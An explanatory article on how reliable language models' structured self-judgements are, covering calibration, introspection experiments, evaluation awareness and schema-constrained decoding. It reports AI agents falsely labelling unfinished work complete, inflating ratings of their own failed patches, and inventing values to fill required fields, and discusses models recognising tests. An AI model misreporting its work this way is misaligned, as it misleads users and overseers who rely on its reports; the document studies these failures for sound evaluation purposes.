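# Asking a Language Model for Structured Judgements About Its Own Context: Reliability, Format Effects and Failure Modes

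## What a structured self-judgement is and how it is tested

A structured self-judgement, or self-label, is an answer in a fixed format that a language model gives about its own current context. The context is all the text, images or audio the model receives when it produces an answer: instructions, conversation, tool results and its own earlier output. Typical self-labels state whether a task is finished, whether a request is ambiguous, whether the user is frustrated, or how sure the model is. Developers ask for them because a program can act on `task_status: "complete"` more easily than on a paragraph of prose.

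In Claude Code, a programming tool, developers can have a Claude model decide whether an action goes ahead. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model's only job is to return a decision as JSON, a common text format for data, with `"ok": true` or `"ok": false`. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveys 17 frameworks for building agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps, using tools and reading their results. In 13 of them, a signal generated by the model determines whether work continues. The sample was hand-picked, so the count is not an estimate for all frameworks. Few of the 13 use a written status label. More often, the loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

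### A support agent and its form

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a replacement "to my office". The agent looks up the order, creates a replacement and tells the customer that it is on its way. The customer types "ok thanks". After each turn the shop's software has the model fill in a form, and this time it gets back:

```json
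{
  "task_status": "complete",
  "request_ambiguous": false,
  "user_state": "satisfied",
  "confidence": 0.9
}
```

If `request_ambiguous` is true, the software sends the customer a question. If `user_state` is `"frustrated"` or `confidence` is below 0.7, it passes the conversation to a person. Otherwise it closes the ticket, as it does here, if `task_status` is `"complete"`, and lets the agent continue if the status is `"in_progress"`.

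But in the shop's database, the replacement order is still a draft, and the customer's account lists two offices. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, uses a similar mistake, a draft order reported as submitted, to illustrate a false report.

### Where errors enter

The software first assembles the context. If the ordering tool returned only "replacement created", the word "draft" never reached the model, and a better-designed form would not supply it.

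The request for the form comes next, usually with a schema, which formally describes the output's required fields, types and permitted values. This request gives the model more text to read, and according to Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs*, asking for a set format also adds a system prompt explaining that format. Unclear definitions cause problems at this step. "Complete" might mean that the agent has nothing left to do, or that the customer's problem is solved. When Wang and colleagues had agents report their stage after handing a customer over to a human, the newest models mostly did not report completion, which fits the second reading.

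The model then generates the form one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and that token is added to the context. When the model reaches `confidence`, the context therefore already contains the word "complete". Wrong values arise during this process, and results can vary between runs because the software may pick tokens partly at random. The model may also produce no form at all. Wang and colleagues count four separate failures: calling a tool instead of reporting, replying without the report, breaking the format, and naming the wrong stage. Constrained decoding, which blocks every next token that would break the schema, deals with format errors but still allows wrong values.

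Then the software parses the text. One of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, gpt-6-astra, was supposed to end each message with a plain stage tag but wrapped every reply in JSON, so the strict parser rejected them all and the model scored 0%. With the wrapper removed, the same replies were correct 99.6% of the time before the agent had acted and 100% mid-task, but only 48.1% once the task was complete, a real weakness that the parsing failure had hidden. Enforcing a schema does not prevent every error either. Anthropic warns that a refusal or a token limit can leave output that does not match the schema, and that a permitted value may come back with different capitalisation. Its system also does not enforce numerical limits, so a `confidence` of 90 can pass where the developer wanted 0.9.

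Finally, a program acts on the result, and it can misinterpret even a sensible reply. Wang and colleagues found that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, sets the status to FINISHED after any reply that has text but no tool call. The same code defines FINISHED as "completed the current task", so an agent that stops halfway to say something is recorded as having finished.

### Does it parse, does it repeat, is it true?

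People often take an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested parsing and correctness separately. Models had to turn each of 300 restaurant orders into a form with a `status` of accepted, needs_clarification or rejected_safety. With schema enforcement on, all four models returned valid forms every time, but Qwen3-30B-A3B chose the right status in only 78.0% of cases and got the whole order right in 30.7%. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 98.7% and 81.3%.

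These are modest open models, and the scoring is harsh (leaving out a default size counts as a failure), so the absolute scores are weak evidence of how well the best current systems perform. The gap also appears in stronger models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, and GPT-5.4 matched the schema 99.3% of the time but filled in 79.8% of values exactly right. The task was extracting facts from documents and transcripts rather than self-labelling, and the scoring was also strict, giving "United States" zero where the answer key has "American".

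Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree with each other, and validity is how closely a measurement agrees with what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the shop requests `task_status` four times from each of three models, using the same context each time. The order is still in draft, so the correct label is `in_progress`.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Pairs of runs that agree | Correct runs |
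|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | complete | complete | complete | complete | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| B | in_progress | complete | in_progress | in_progress | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| C | in_progress | in_progress | in_progress | in_progress | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

Model A is perfectly reliable and always wrong. Rerunning the form would never expose it, and would make B look like the worse choice.

Qwen 3 8B is close to A. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested it and other models as judges that pick the better of two answers. It had the highest test–retest reliability in the study, 0.992 out of 1. Yet its rate of choosing the answer in a given position was 19 percentage points from an even split, and its Cohen's kappa was only 0.289 on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct verdicts.

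Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If 90 of 100 customers are calm and a model labels all 100 calm, it is right 90% of the time, but chance agreement is also 90% and kappa is 0. The correction matters a good deal in practice. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between answers, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every one of the 21 judges.

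### Measuring the confidence field

A confidence of 0.9 is neither right nor wrong on a single occasion, so researchers look at many forms together. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: among all forms with a confidence of 0.9, about nine in ten should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect. To compute it, one sorts the forms into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps by group size:

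ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of forms in group b and N is the total number of forms. For example, consider 20 forms, of which ten have a confidence of 0.9 and ten have a confidence of 0.6. If six forms in each group are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

Recalibration corrects stated probabilities with a formula fitted to past outcomes. In this example it would replace 0.9 with 0.6, and the ECE on these forms would fall to 0. One common method, Platt scaling, converts the stated probability p to log-odds, s = ln(p / (1 − p)), and replaces p with 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), where a and b are the fitted parameters. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a stated 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a stated 0.5 stays at 0.5.

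After the correction, all 20 forms carry the same 0.6, which is correct on average but doesn't help in deciding which forms to trust. The original numbers didn't help either, since right answers were equally common in both groups. They lacked discrimination, which is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The 20 forms have an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose instead that two right forms carry 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones carry 0.8 and 0.3. The right form has the higher number in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Platt scaling with a positive a keeps scores in the same order and so leaves AUROC unchanged, which means that recalibrating won't help a shop whose confidence field doesn't separate good forms from bad ones.

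Norman and colleagues left calibration out of their study because most providers do not expose the probabilities that models assign to tokens. A number in a `confidence` field is easier to obtain, but it is a different quantity because the model writes it as text, like any other field.

### Where the ground truth comes from

Apart from repeatability, all of this requires ground truth, the independently established fact against which researchers score a label.

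For `task_status`, the shop can check its database. Wang and colleagues do the equivalent on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. They replay the conversation up to the moment of the report in a fresh copy of the environment and record its state before looking at the model's label. This check can still be wrong. The state doesn't show whether an agent still needs information or is ready to act, so they accept either label. An earlier version of their rule also treated 20 tasks as complete from the first turn because it ignored a required hand-off to a human. They replaced it after an audit.

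Knowing the true state also lets researchers score successes and failures separately. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), robot-control agents end a task with a `success_claim` that a verifier checks. The Astra system correctly claimed success on 54 of 55 successful attempts and correctly reported failure on 14 of 20 failed ones. The combined score of 68 out of 75 obscures the lower accuracy on failed attempts, which matters most to software deciding when to stop.

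To test `request_ambiguous`, researchers can write cases that deliberately leave something unresolved. In Li's benchmark, a customer orders a classic burger with pineapple, but the menu has no pineapple, so `needs_clarification` is correct by construction. The lamp customer's account leaves the same kind of gap because it lists two offices. Requests from real users have no predetermined correct label, so researchers ask annotators whether a request needs a clarifying question, and annotators may disagree about which assumptions are safe to make.

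The evidence is weakest for `user_state`. No database records whether the customer who typed "ok thanks" was satisfied. The best available evidence is the customer's own report, and outsiders' judgements are a poor substitute for it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then gave the posts to other people and to five language models. Agreement with the posters' own labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. On F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed emotions and false alarms, the models averaged 0.40. Human annotators scored 0.32 when they shared the poster's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 when they did not. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may score higher, but this does not affect the human results.

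Annotators also disagree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators judged which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying, with a tie allowed, and agreed 47.4% of the time (κ = 0.189). A model that scores well against labels like these is matching annotators' guesses about what would satisfy the user.

Part of the difficulty is that the text may not show how the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. GPT-5.1 tried to identify those replies from only the user's next message and scored about 26% on a measure of precision, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. Self-reports can also be wrong, because people may be polite or forget, but they come from the person who had the feeling.

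The ground truth for `confidence` is whether the other labels were right, so a confidence about `user_state` is only as testable as `user_state` itself.

### Three judging settings

In the shop, the model that served the customer fills in the form in the same conversation, below its own messages. The shop could instead paste the transcript into a new conversation and ask a fresh copy of the model the same question. It could also send the transcript to a different model, which rules out introspection about the original work (a report that depends on the model's internal state, not only on text anyone could read).

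*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less accurately models judge their work in the context where they produced it than in a fresh one. Models wrote patches for real software issues and rated their correctness from 0 to 10, with the project's tests as ground truth. In a fresh context, the ratings separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC fell to 0.92 when the rating came in the turn after the patch, and to 0.89 when it came in the same response. The inflated ratings went mostly to patches that failed. The effect came from placing the patch in the model's own turn, and telling the model it had written the patch was not enough to produce it.

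The bias was also strongest for work that the model had just generated, and weak or absent for work by others pasted into its turn. Many tests use fixed examples, so they can make a model look like a better judge than it will be in its own conversation.

Wang and colleagues' results give a similar reason for caution. claude-opus-5 reported the correct stage 63.6% of the time at the end of live telecom dialogues, but 98.8% of the time at the finished checkpoint of a controlled test in which the authors had scripted the earlier assistant turns. The tasks also differed, so the scripting may not have caused the gap, but accuracy in one setting could not have been predicted from accuracy in the other.

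Much of the evidence on user state comes from models reading conversations they took no part in. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026), for example, three models repeatedly scored call-centre conversations, and only 31 of 213 metrics met the study's reliability criteria. The experiment did not test models judging their own conversations, as a support agent does when it labels a customer's mood straight after giving an unhelpful answer.

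## Reading the text or reporting an internal state

When the shop's model fills in `task_status`, it can use the text in its context, which anyone with the transcript could also read. It might also draw on its activations, the numbers the network computes internally for each token. The computation for a later token can use the activations of earlier ones, so a report about an earlier internal state is possible. Researchers who study introspection investigate whether models make such reports and how accurate they are.

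Whether a label comes from the text or from an internal state affects which model should fill in the form. If the label depends only on the text, a different model can supply it, which avoids the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated work in their own turn. If a model has access to information about itself that the transcript doesn't show, there is a reason to ask that model.

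The model may no longer have all the text it wrote. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that some chat systems strip out the reasoning from earlier turns before the next turn begins. In such a system, when a form is sent after the customer's "ok thanks", the model can reread its replies but not the reasoning behind them. If the form asks why it chose one office address over the other, its answer may be a reconstruction.

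### The privileged-access test

To tell whether a model is reading the text or reporting an internal state, researchers compare it with an outside observer. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) counts a fact as introspective if the model reports it correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model's own process must be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. It gives the example of a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them, and correctly says that they have a fever. The report is accurate and their temperature caused it, but anyone could have made the same report by reading the thermometer.

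Accuracy alone does not show that a model is introspecting. If a model labels its own state correctly 90% of the time and an observer with the same transcript also reaches 90%, the result is no evidence that the model has privileged access to that state.

Most self-labels can be correct without privileged access to the model's internal state. `task_status` describes an order, `request_ambiguous` a message and `user_state` a customer, so a careful reader of the transcript could get all three right. `confidence` comes closest to describing a state of the network. Privileged access would not have helped with the lamp order, because even a perfect reading of the model's activations would not have shown what was in the database.

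### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best evidence that models can know something about themselves that others don't comes from Binder and colleagues. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to answer questions about hypothetical prompts. A question might give the start of a sentence and ask for the second character of the model's completion, or ask whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt in a separate context to see what the model did. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on datasets neither had seen in training.

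Llama 3.1 70B answered 48.5% of the questions about itself correctly, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, scored 31.8% on the same questions about Llama. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on questions about itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on questions about GPT-4o. Each model was more accurate about itself than the other model was, so general ability can't explain the advantage. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

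In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data contained no questions about GPT-4o itself. After this training, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. One possible mechanism is self-simulation, in which the network internally works out the answer it would give and then computes a property of that answer.

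The ability was narrow. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they could not beat that baseline on questions about long outputs, such as the length of their own response or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama also lost its advantage over another model in predicting its own behaviour when the question was whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", which is much closer to a practical self-label. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%.

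Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for introspection in models without special training. Language models assign a probability to any piece of text, so a researcher can measure directly which of two sentences a model prefers:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

A second preference, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of presentation. If a model introspects, its ΔMeta should track its own ΔDirect more closely than it tracks the ΔDirect of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

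Across 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers found no such effect. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they had understood them. But the correlation between their answers and the probabilities they assigned never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. After accounting for similarity between models, the researchers found that a model's answers agreed no more with its own probabilities than with those of a similar model. The results were the same when the models had to choose the more likely next word, a simpler task, even in nonsense text that had no correct answer.

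Song and colleagues suggest that Binder's team got a positive result because they fine-tuned their models and did not control for similarity between models. The second objection has some merit, but it does not easily explain why GPT-4o's self-predictions changed along with its behaviour. Song and colleagues also accept that larger closed models might succeed where theirs failed. Their experiment, which used no fine-tuning, is the closer comparison for a developer who sends a form to an off-the-shelf model.

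### Temperature reports follow the style of the text

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks tokens. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan used it to illustrate a "lightweight" kind of introspection, which requires only that a report be accurate and that the state it describes helped cause the report. They had Google's Gemini write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. With the right prompt, Gemini answered correctly at both settings, although it had no access to the temperature value.

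Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the exercise with four newer models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, but also varied the request, asking for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They then had each model judge the temperature used for sentences written by the others. Models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

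This test was hard to pass because the setting belongs to the software around the network and affects only the output text. Many facts that developers might ask for are of the same type, such as the time, the number of retries left, or whether a message was delivered. A model asked for one of them can still produce a fluent answer from whatever in the text seems related.

### Changing the internal state directly

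A model's failure to sense an outside setting is weak evidence about whether it can sense its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this second ability by altering those states. He recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern representing that word's concept. He added the pattern to the activations in one layer while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The visible text was the same with and without the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up on open models, prints a version of the prompt in which the user says that half of the trials will contain an injection.

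Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own output. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials with nothing injected. The injections also produced no extra affirmative answers to unrelated questions, so they did not simply make the model more inclined to say yes.

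Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question "did I do this?" He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used something else to decide whether the word was its own.

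The model still usually failed. In one trial, with the concept "ocean" injected, it denied noticing anything and then said that the ocean was calm. Even when it succeeded, it embellished its answers with descriptions of how the injection felt, which nobody can check. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 injected trials suggested any awareness of the concept. A form that doesn't mention the possibility of a strange internal state is more like this last condition.

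### Introspection or a sense that something is odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that concept injection tests something an outside reader can't see, but they dispute what a correct answer shows. If every trial is either normal or injected, "my activations were changed" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not change its activations.

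Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey found in Claude, detecting a fair number of injected thoughts with few false alarms. But they also often reported an injected thought on the "obsessed" trials. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The Claude models have not been tested this way because outsiders cannot alter their activations.

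Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. In one experiment, the labels described how strongly Llama 3 70B held to a remembered fact when the prompt contradicted it. The model predicted them with 46% accuracy. A simple classifier that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50%, so one could guess the labels from the input without seeing the activations.

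In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) answer the objection about injected thoughts with a harder task. They gave models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none", and only the first token of the answer counted. A vague sense that something is wrong isn't enough to identify the right one of ten positions. Qwen3 4B found it in 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Injecting random patterns of the same size did not produce this result.

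The researchers then traced how the model produces its answer. In the middle layers, a group of 32 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) affects whether the model reports a position. Copying their outputs from an injected run into a normal one produces false reports, and copying in the other direction suppresses true ones. One or two heads in a later layer help select the position. Redirecting their attention to a different word usually changes the answer to that word's position.

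These figures are a best case, because Zou and colleagues tuned the layer and strength of the injection for accuracy and kept the 300 concepts that worked best. Performance also depended heavily on labelling. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection, and on most of them it reported a change that hadn't happened.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested a broader set of internal changes and found no ability to report them. He altered activations, attention heads and other components in eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. The AUROC for telling real changes from sham ones was 0.5007, about chance. Yet a simple classifier reading the activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and a model fine-tuned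 for this kind of report correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer separated real from sham changes with an AUROC of 0.647.

Training can connect an internal state to a report, sometimes unintentionally. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character's preferences were random weights on five attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The training data never stated these weights. In a separate context, the researchers asked the model to give the weights as JSON.

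| Stage of training | Do choices fit the intended weights? | Do stated weights fit the choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model learned to make the choices long before it could describe them, and it was never trained to describe them. In a follow-up with 32 matched pairs of models, both models in each pair returned valid JSON at least 90% of the time and chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The accurate models used more similar internal components for choosing and reporting than the inaccurate ones did. That difference could one day help to identify trustworthy reports, but a program that receives only the JSON cannot detect it.

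The case for introspection is that changing a model's internal state while holding the text fixed can change its report in the right direction, and that researchers have found some of the components responsible. Zou and colleagues argue that noticing an internal anomaly is introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely translate it into words. Sceptics such as Singh and colleagues argue that reliable detection isn't enough, because a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold would detect changes reliably without monitoring anything as a state of its own. Part of this disagreement is about what "introspection" means, which detection scores can't settle.

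The sceptics' evidence matters more than the positive results for someone designing a form. The positive results depend on special training, a prompt that explains what to look for, or artificial changes of carefully chosen strength. None of them shows an off-the-shelf model noticing a naturally occurring internal problem, such as having lost track of a customer's request, and reporting it in a field.

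### How full is the context?

The length of the context is an intermediate case. The model receives all the tokens, but no sentence states how many there are. The model has to estimate the total, which software can compute exactly.

Shao and colleagues gave three models 50 inputs of varying length and compared their token estimates with the provider's count. GPT-5.4 came closest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. On longer inputs, the models repeatedly gave the same few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens. They conjecture that these values come from token counts seen in training. If so, the models were recalling plausible numbers rather than measuring anything.

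The researchers then inserted a true token count a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the input. Estimates improved, and they improved more when the count was closer to the point where the model had to answer. In their main experiments on long tasks, they reminded models shortly before the context filled up instead of relying on them to notice.

Models need this number when they manage their own context, deciding what to delete or summarise before it fills up. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the usual arrangement, in which the surrounding software summarises the history at a fixed threshold. The self-managing models had a live usage indicator, an instruction to consider summarising only once the context was 85% full, and a warning near the limit. On 90 questions about US government finances, with a 32,000-token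 limit, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% under the usual arrangement and 56% when it managed its own context. The gains shrank as the limit increased.

Other models used the same information differently. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro edited their context in 42–53% of tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 4%. After a warning that space was running out, Opus mostly gave an answer. It scored below the software-managed version except when the budget was large.

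The instruction about 85% made a large difference to when some models summarised their history. Without it, Kimi first did so when a 128,000-token context was typically only 29% full, compared with 84% with it. With a 256,000-token context, removing the instruction lowered DeepSeek's figure from 83% to 40%. The researchers call this early summarising "context anxiety". Without the instruction, both models also scored about 8 points below the software-managed version at budgets of 128,000 tokens or more. A model can learn from a usage figure how much space is left, but not when to act on it or whether the rest of the task will fit.

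### Is this a test or real use?

Some developers and safety researchers want to know whether a model believes it is in a test. Whether it actually is in one depends on what the model is connected to, not on its text or activations. The model can only infer this from clues, such as an implausibly tidy scenario or a question in the style of a known benchmark.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats. The models tested are now well over a year old, and current ones may be more accurate.

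A good average score gives little protection when a mistake could do serious harm. Suppose the instructions for a security test describe the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected the agent to the internet. If the agent trusts its instructions over any evidence that the systems are real, it could damage someone else's computers.

The agent in this example has a statement about where it is, but the statement is false. Adding facts to the context therefore helps only if they come from a check of the actual system. The sentence "this is a sandbox" in a prompt template stays there after someone changes the network settings, even if it is no longer true. Software that tests the connection before each run can report the current state, and can block outside access whatever the model concludes.

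The same approach would fix the shop's form. Before asking for `task_status`, the software should look up the order and put `order_state: "draft"` into the context. It should also count the tokens and retries itself. If the lookup fails, the software should record the state as unknown so the model doesn't have to guess. The model can then focus on judging what is in the text, such as whether "my office" identifies one address when the account lists two.

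## What forcing an answer into a schema does to accuracy

A developer can get `task_status` in a fixed format by asking for it in the prompt, enforcing it with constrained decoding, or both. Asking changes the text the model reads, while constrained decoding only restricts which tokens the software may pick. Researchers who found that structured output lowers accuracy have often measured the two together, which is one reason their results conflict.

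### How constrained decoding picks a label

The software first converts the schema into rules about what may follow what. Then, for each token:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software works out which tokens could continue the text without breaking the schema. After `"task_status": "`, only the start of a permitted label qualifies.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking).
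4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again (renormalising).
5. It picks a token from the result and moves on to the next position.

For a token t, steps 3 and 4 amount to:

P_C(t) = P(t) / Z if the schema permits t, and 0 otherwise

Here P(t) is the model's original probability for t, given the prompt and everything generated so far, and Z is the total original probability of all the permitted tokens.

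Suppose the shop's ordering tool has returned a vague message and each status label is a single token. The model gives half its probability to `unclear`, but the developer left that label out of the schema.

| Label | Model's probability | After masking and renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| `unclear` | 0.50 | 0 |
| `complete` | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| `in_progress` | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| `blocked` | 0.05 | 0.10 |

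Z is 0.50, so the probability of each allowed label doubles. `complete` is still twice as likely as `in_progress`, and the model has received no new information about the order. But the most likely output has changed from `unclear` to `complete`, so the shop's software closes the ticket. The finished form doesn't show that half the probability was on `unclear`, which the schema did not allow.

Labels often take several tokens, and masking one token at a time can then distort the choice further. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this method myopic because it checks whether a token is legal now and ignores which continuations were likely to follow. Suppose a schema permits only `in_progress` and `blocked`, while the model gives 0.55 to "incomplete", 0.05 to "in_progress" and 0.40 to "blocked". If the first two both start with the token "in", that token has a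 probability of 0.60. The mask allows it, then blocks every continuation except the rest of `in_progress`, so the software outputs `in_progress` 60% of the time. Renormalising over whole labels would have reduced that to 11%. Labels with different first tokens avoid the problem.

### When masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking is harmless under certain conditions. They hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and consider only the final answer. Without a constraint, expected accuracy is the probability of the right answer, P(Y*). If the schema permits that answer, its probability under the constraint is:

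P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each of the answer's T tokens has its own Z. No Z can be greater than 1, so dividing by them can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues call the requirement that the schema permit the right answer "soundness".

In the example above, the chance of a correct label rises from 0.15 to 0.30 if the order is in progress, but falls from 0.50 to zero if the right answer is `unclear`. The theorem also doesn't account for how harmful each mistake is. When the order is in progress, the chance of a wrong `complete` also doubles, from 0.30 to 0.60, and a wrong `complete` does more damage than an `unclear` that the software could have passed to a person.

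The proof counts a correct answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it from the reply. It also treats the right answer as one exact sequence of tokens, although the same JSON object can be written with different spacing or field order. A constraint that allows only one of these versions might rule out the one the model would have completed correctly.

### Leaving out "unknown"

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what happens when a schema doesn't allow the right answer. In one task, 13 models read a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies and had to describe how people were reacting. They weren't shown the text of the replies, so any specific claim about the reaction was invented. The models answered in prose, in JSON with an `insufficient_evidence` or null option for every field, or in JSON with required fields and no such option.

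| Model | Prose | JSON with the option | JSON without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |

The figures are the share of replies that invented a reaction. The form most clearly caused the error in GPT-5.5, which almost never invented anything when it had a way to avoid it. Sonnet's inventions had little to do with the form. Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it broke the format every time and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. Usman asked for the schema in these trials but did not enforce it. Strict masking would have blocked the prose refusals.

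A second task resembles the shop's `user_state` field. The models received support tickets with details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. When the sentiment field was required, GPT-5.5 invented a value in all 20 trials, for example calling the customer "frustrated" based on high priority and three earlier contacts. It never invented a customer quote in the same forms, because the quote field accepted free text and it could write "no quote available". The sentiment field accepted only values from a fixed list, which had no option for missing information. The three Claude models, including Sonnet, invented nothing on these tickets, so a model's behaviour on one form is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. When the transcript was present, all four models filled in every field correctly.

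Telling the model not to guess did not reliably make up for the missing option. When Usman added an instruction not to infer sentiment, GPT-5.5 and three of the five other models still invented a sentiment every time under the required schema. This part of the experiment had only ten trials per model.

Adding an `insufficient_evidence` option is not always enough either. The nine open models in the study invented reactions in 60–100% of trials even when the option was available. Usman then enforced the schema on five of them, still permitting the option. In 203 trials, they never used it for the three fields that described the reaction, but used it 12 times for a field about how controversial the post was. Usman concludes that the models avoid the option where choosing it would mean not giving an answer. They may simply give it little probability wherever a plausible value is available. Masking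 cannot help in that case, because it removes illegal tokens and does not make an unlikely legal token more likely.

Other studies also give mixed results. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting sources and a "Can't be answered" option, but most of the models still answered in most cases. *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation* (2025) reports that a null placeholder substantially reduced invented values, but this result is for diffusion models, which do not write strictly from left to right.

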